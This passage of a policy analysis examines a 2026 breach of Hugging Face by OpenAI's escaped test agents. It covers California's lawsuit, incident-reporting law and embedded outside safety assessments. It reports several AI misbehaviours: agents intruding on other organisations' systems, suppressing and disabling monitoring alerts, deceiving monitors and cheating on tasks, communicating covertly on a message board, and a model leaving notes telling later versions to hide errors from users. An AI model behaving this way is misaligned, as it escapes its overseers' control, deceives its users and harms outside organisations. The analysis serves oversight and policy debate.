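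These claims also avoid the problem of intent, because Bonta does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

The suit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tests its models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the company's models fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

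No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged some of the underlying facts, including that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that earlier signals should have triggered a response, but it disputes how Bonta characterises its conduct. A spokesperson said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

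Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has told investigators. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal records, the public may learn more from this case than from the confidential reports filed under SB 53.

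### Other investigations

Other states have also acted. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says a group of attorneys general accused OpenAI of releasing an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says the agents were not released but escaped from an internal test. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over allegedly deceptive and unfair practices. ASPI reports that Florida later asked a court to temporarily halt ChatGPT's development, citing the Hugging Face breach among its reasons.

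The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks from their products, according to a spokesperson cited by Axios and, in turn, ASPI. An investigation does not mean the agency has found a violation.

In Europe, the Commission can gather evidence by requesting documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. A request does not establish a breach. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

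### Arguments over mandatory reporting

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address slow detection, which reporting deadlines do not address. In the passages quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asks for better monitoring and security but does not propose that developers report more incidents.

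The best argument for mandatory reporting is that hearing about one developer's incident can help others find their own. Anthropic found its first three intrusions, some of them months old, only after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. An earlier report to other developers might have prompted them to check their test environments before more agents escaped. SB 53 would not guarantee such warnings even if its definition were broader, because reports go to the state, which may share them with other public bodies but has no duty to warn other developers.

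Incident reports also give legislators evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that governments risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they act too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose what they know. The paper concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and the state's response to the Hugging Face breach supports that conclusion.

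SB 53 lets a developer amend its first report, and the EU's Code asks for a brief initial report, followed by updates and a final account. Because the existing laws allow for corrections, opponents of short deadlines make a weak objection when they warn that early reports will be wrong.

#### Where to draw the line

Deciding what to report is a more serious problem. In criticising a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, that law still had no settled definition of what companies must report.

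A broad definition of a reportable incident could also overwhelm officials. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If 20,000 of these had been reportable, an official spending half an hour on each would have needed 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

A duty to report whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission would be easier to manage. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, a number that a small office could handle. The duty would cover the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. It would miss harmful conduct that involves no intrusion, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

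California's scheduled reviews of SB 53 may not change the law's definition of an incident. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but it does not have to review what counts as an incident.

#### Liability for what a report reveals

Companies may hesitate to disclose their failures if others can use the disclosure against them. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a less candid report would have been safer. This is a stronger argument against relying on voluntary disclosure than against a legal duty, because a duty takes away the option of saying nothing, though a mandatory report can still be vague.

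One remedy is to limit how regulators may use incident reports. Piper Alderman notes that Australia's announcement did not mention such protection, although the government's review recommended exploring ways to support the reporting of incidents and near-misses. The protection should cover the report but leave the underlying facts open to investigation. Otherwise a developer could shield itself from a lawsuit by reporting the evidence first.

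#### Finding what nobody reported

A duty to report also works only if someone can find out when a developer breaks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general. It also protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who learned that a test agent had copied a few files from another company would have trouble using either protection, because the developer had no duty to report the intrusion and the danger may have been too small.

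## Outside assessment, and whether safeguards have kept pace with agents

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, the day California sued the company, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Evaluators have more often tested a nearly finished model remotely.

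Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had argued for the change in September. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### What each assessor may examine

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
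|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
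| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | One report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claim about training is already in some doubt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling later versions to hide errors from users.

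METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. It proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have agreed in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not decided what it will cover.

Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and office space. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such a model, so a similar discovery by Transluce would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

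Goodfire, which studies the computations inside models, is the least like an auditor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive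 conversation.

Under these rules, an engineer outside the approved group who knows, for example, that a monitor was off for a weekend cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence. If an approved engineer reports the gap, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rules are poorly suited to the most obvious organisational failure before the Hugging Face breach, when the leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the agents' message board, although staff did.

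OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement. Such explanations will let readers see where evidence is missing, but can't provide that evidence. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

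Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation before OpenAI fired him, also criticised the company, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that it wanted to walk back.

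OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, which will help show whether OpenAI follows through.

The terms of outside assessment have already improved in one respect. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's agent monitoring. The researchers found a weakness that could have left hundreds of actions unmonitored, and another that might have let Codex agents act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot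 review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### A more demanding design

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessment closer to the permanent inspection found in nuclear power and banking. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. The assessment would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out.

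They recommend starting with alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents. OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None is primarily a test of containment, which failed in July and again in September.

Anthropic's commitment goes further than OpenAI's pilots. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis so that outsiders could verify whether the company follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic also hosted the first such assessment, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of its internal agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The assessment was useful, but it did not cover the external test environments where Claude had been reaching real systems since January.

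Developers have some reason to be cautious, because assessors who move freely around an office will encounter trade secrets, and companies fear that they could take them to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and included this among seven principles it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for an exploitable flaw, but there is less reason to delay a finding that staff ignored an alert, because it gives attackers little to exploit.

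### The White House accord and mandatory audits

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for a company that chooses a narrow assessment or none.

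Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, had no comparable check. The Illinois law also requires these developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

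A compliance audit is narrower than an embedded assessment. An auditor can find that a developer broke a requirement, but a developer can meet every requirement and still have a sandbox that its agents can escape. An auditor can also miss what happens between visits. One who visited OpenAI in April 2026 would have left before the agents started their message board in May, and might not have returned until the following spring.

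### The argument that safeguards lag behind agents

Siddik argues that a filter judges a single moment, so it does not contain an agent that acts over many steps. Researchers have mostly studied sandboxes, permissions and other controls separately, so they know less about how these work together while an agent is running. The evidence is also new, and only 12 of the 99 sources in Siddik's review were peer-reviewed.

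The GTG-1002 campaign supports this point. But the criticism fits the safeguards of 2025 better than those of late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic now also look for harm across long sequences of actions. The remaining problem is often how developers respond after detection, as OpenAI's slow response to the September escape showed.

Protection is also uneven between products and tests. Woodward and Rogoyski, two computer scientists at the University of Surrey, argue that regulators focus on the terms on which companies release models and pay too little attention to how they deploy and contain them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats a substantial share of the near-term risk as a problem of containment and deployment. In June, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that exposed minor flaws, when OpenAI's test agents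 were already communicating without permission and had reached the internet.

Outsiders also struggle to verify what developers claim. Apollo gives three reasons why testing a finished model is inadequate: serious risks can arise during internal use, safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Verification is also difficult in the case of the Hugging Face breach because much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which itself ran the experiments showing that its missing safeguards would have helped.

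Access alone does not solve this, because assessors may have to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, as METR and Redwood's investigators did. Six people working for four months will face the same problem if OpenAI gives them millions of pages of agent activity.

The final argument is that standards follow incidents. OpenAI extended its monitoring, Anthropic set conditions for outside testers, and US agencies published their incident guidance only after agents had entered other organisations' systems. The World Internet Conference found a similar weakness among governments. Most of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Its assessment only covered developments up to 31 August, so it did not include the American guidance or Australia's proposed law.

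New standards often respond to accidents, so their timing is weak evidence of neglect. NIST had also held its workshop on AI incidents two months before the Hugging Face breach. A more serious problem is that rules already in force did not apply. California concluded that the breach fell below its reporting threshold.

### Replies to the argument

Most of the known intrusions by developers' own agents happened in tests with reduced safeguards, so they provide little evidence about the products people can buy. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the OpenAI models had "gone rogue", because this shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits.

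This is a good reason not to treat the test incidents as a failure rate for products. It does not show that safeguards kept pace, because the isolation meant to replace the missing protections was itself a safeguard. It also fits some of the cases badly, because the models' behaviour mattered as well as the mistakes of the people running them. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching public spending and had not been told to hack anything. At Hugging Face, a few agents recognised that the attack was unethical and left, while hundreds continued.

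Developers can also point to their own openness. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents that no victim had reported, and OpenAI invited critics to examine its worst failure. Much of the evidence for the claim that safeguards lag comes from these disclosures. But voluntary disclosure has been slow and uneven, and Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper reported them.

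A stronger reply is that the developers made repairs quickly. By the end of August, OpenAI had introduced new monitoring and Anthropic had begun to block dangerous actions during tests. These are large improvements for a few weeks' work, but neither company needed a scientific breakthrough to make them, which suggests that much of this could have been built earlier. The first repairs were also incomplete, as OpenAI found when it attacked its own environments before restarting training.

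Heavier restrictions would also burden defenders, as commercial filters did Hugging Face's responders. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar problem for whole countries: when Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and government users in allied states lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence.

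That objection applies to refusals, access tiers and export controls. It barely applies to isolating and monitoring a developer's own tests, because those measures take nothing away from hospitals or security firms. OpenAI itself bears the extra computing load, which it estimates at 20%. A developer could therefore isolate and monitor its tests much more strictly while giving verified defenders more freedom.

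Woodward and Rogoyski also caution against exaggerating what the attackers' models can do. The campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI does not yet give attackers access to systems with sound basic security. AISI's Zero Energy results make that claim harder to defend. However, no security team was watching that network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had found in March that the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

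### Open-weight models

A developer's restrictions can delay misuse only until attackers can get similar ability elsewhere. In July 2026 AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
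| Average progress through a 32-step simulated corporate attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Most severe outcome on 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. An open-weight model completed an attack of this kind about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did. But one success in ten is much less useful to an attacker than six or seven, and Kimi K3 never achieved the worst outcome on the browser-engine flaws. AISI's general estimate of a four-to-six-month lag falls between what these two comparisons suggest.

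Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison understates how hard those models would be for customers to misuse.

A lead of several months is still useful if defenders use it to repair software. But so far, maintainers have patched only a small fraction of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models have found. At that pace, much of the software that restricted models have examined will still be vulnerable when an unrestricted model can find the same flaws.

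### Stolen weights

Theft could end a developer's lead much sooner. Someone who copied the weights of GPT-6 Cyber or Claude Mythos 5, and had enough computing power to run them, could use the model without identity checks, classifiers or monitoring. The developer could not get the copy back. Every access tier therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, and the agents a developer tests are increasingly able to attack that security.

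Outside assessors could check this protection. Charnock and colleagues list the security of model weights among the areas that embedded assessments should eventually cover, but none of OpenAI's first four assessments covers it. Bringing in more people creates some risk, which developers can reduce by keeping the work on their premises. During the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied METR and Redwood's researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that physical controls like these make on-site work safer than remote work with the same access.
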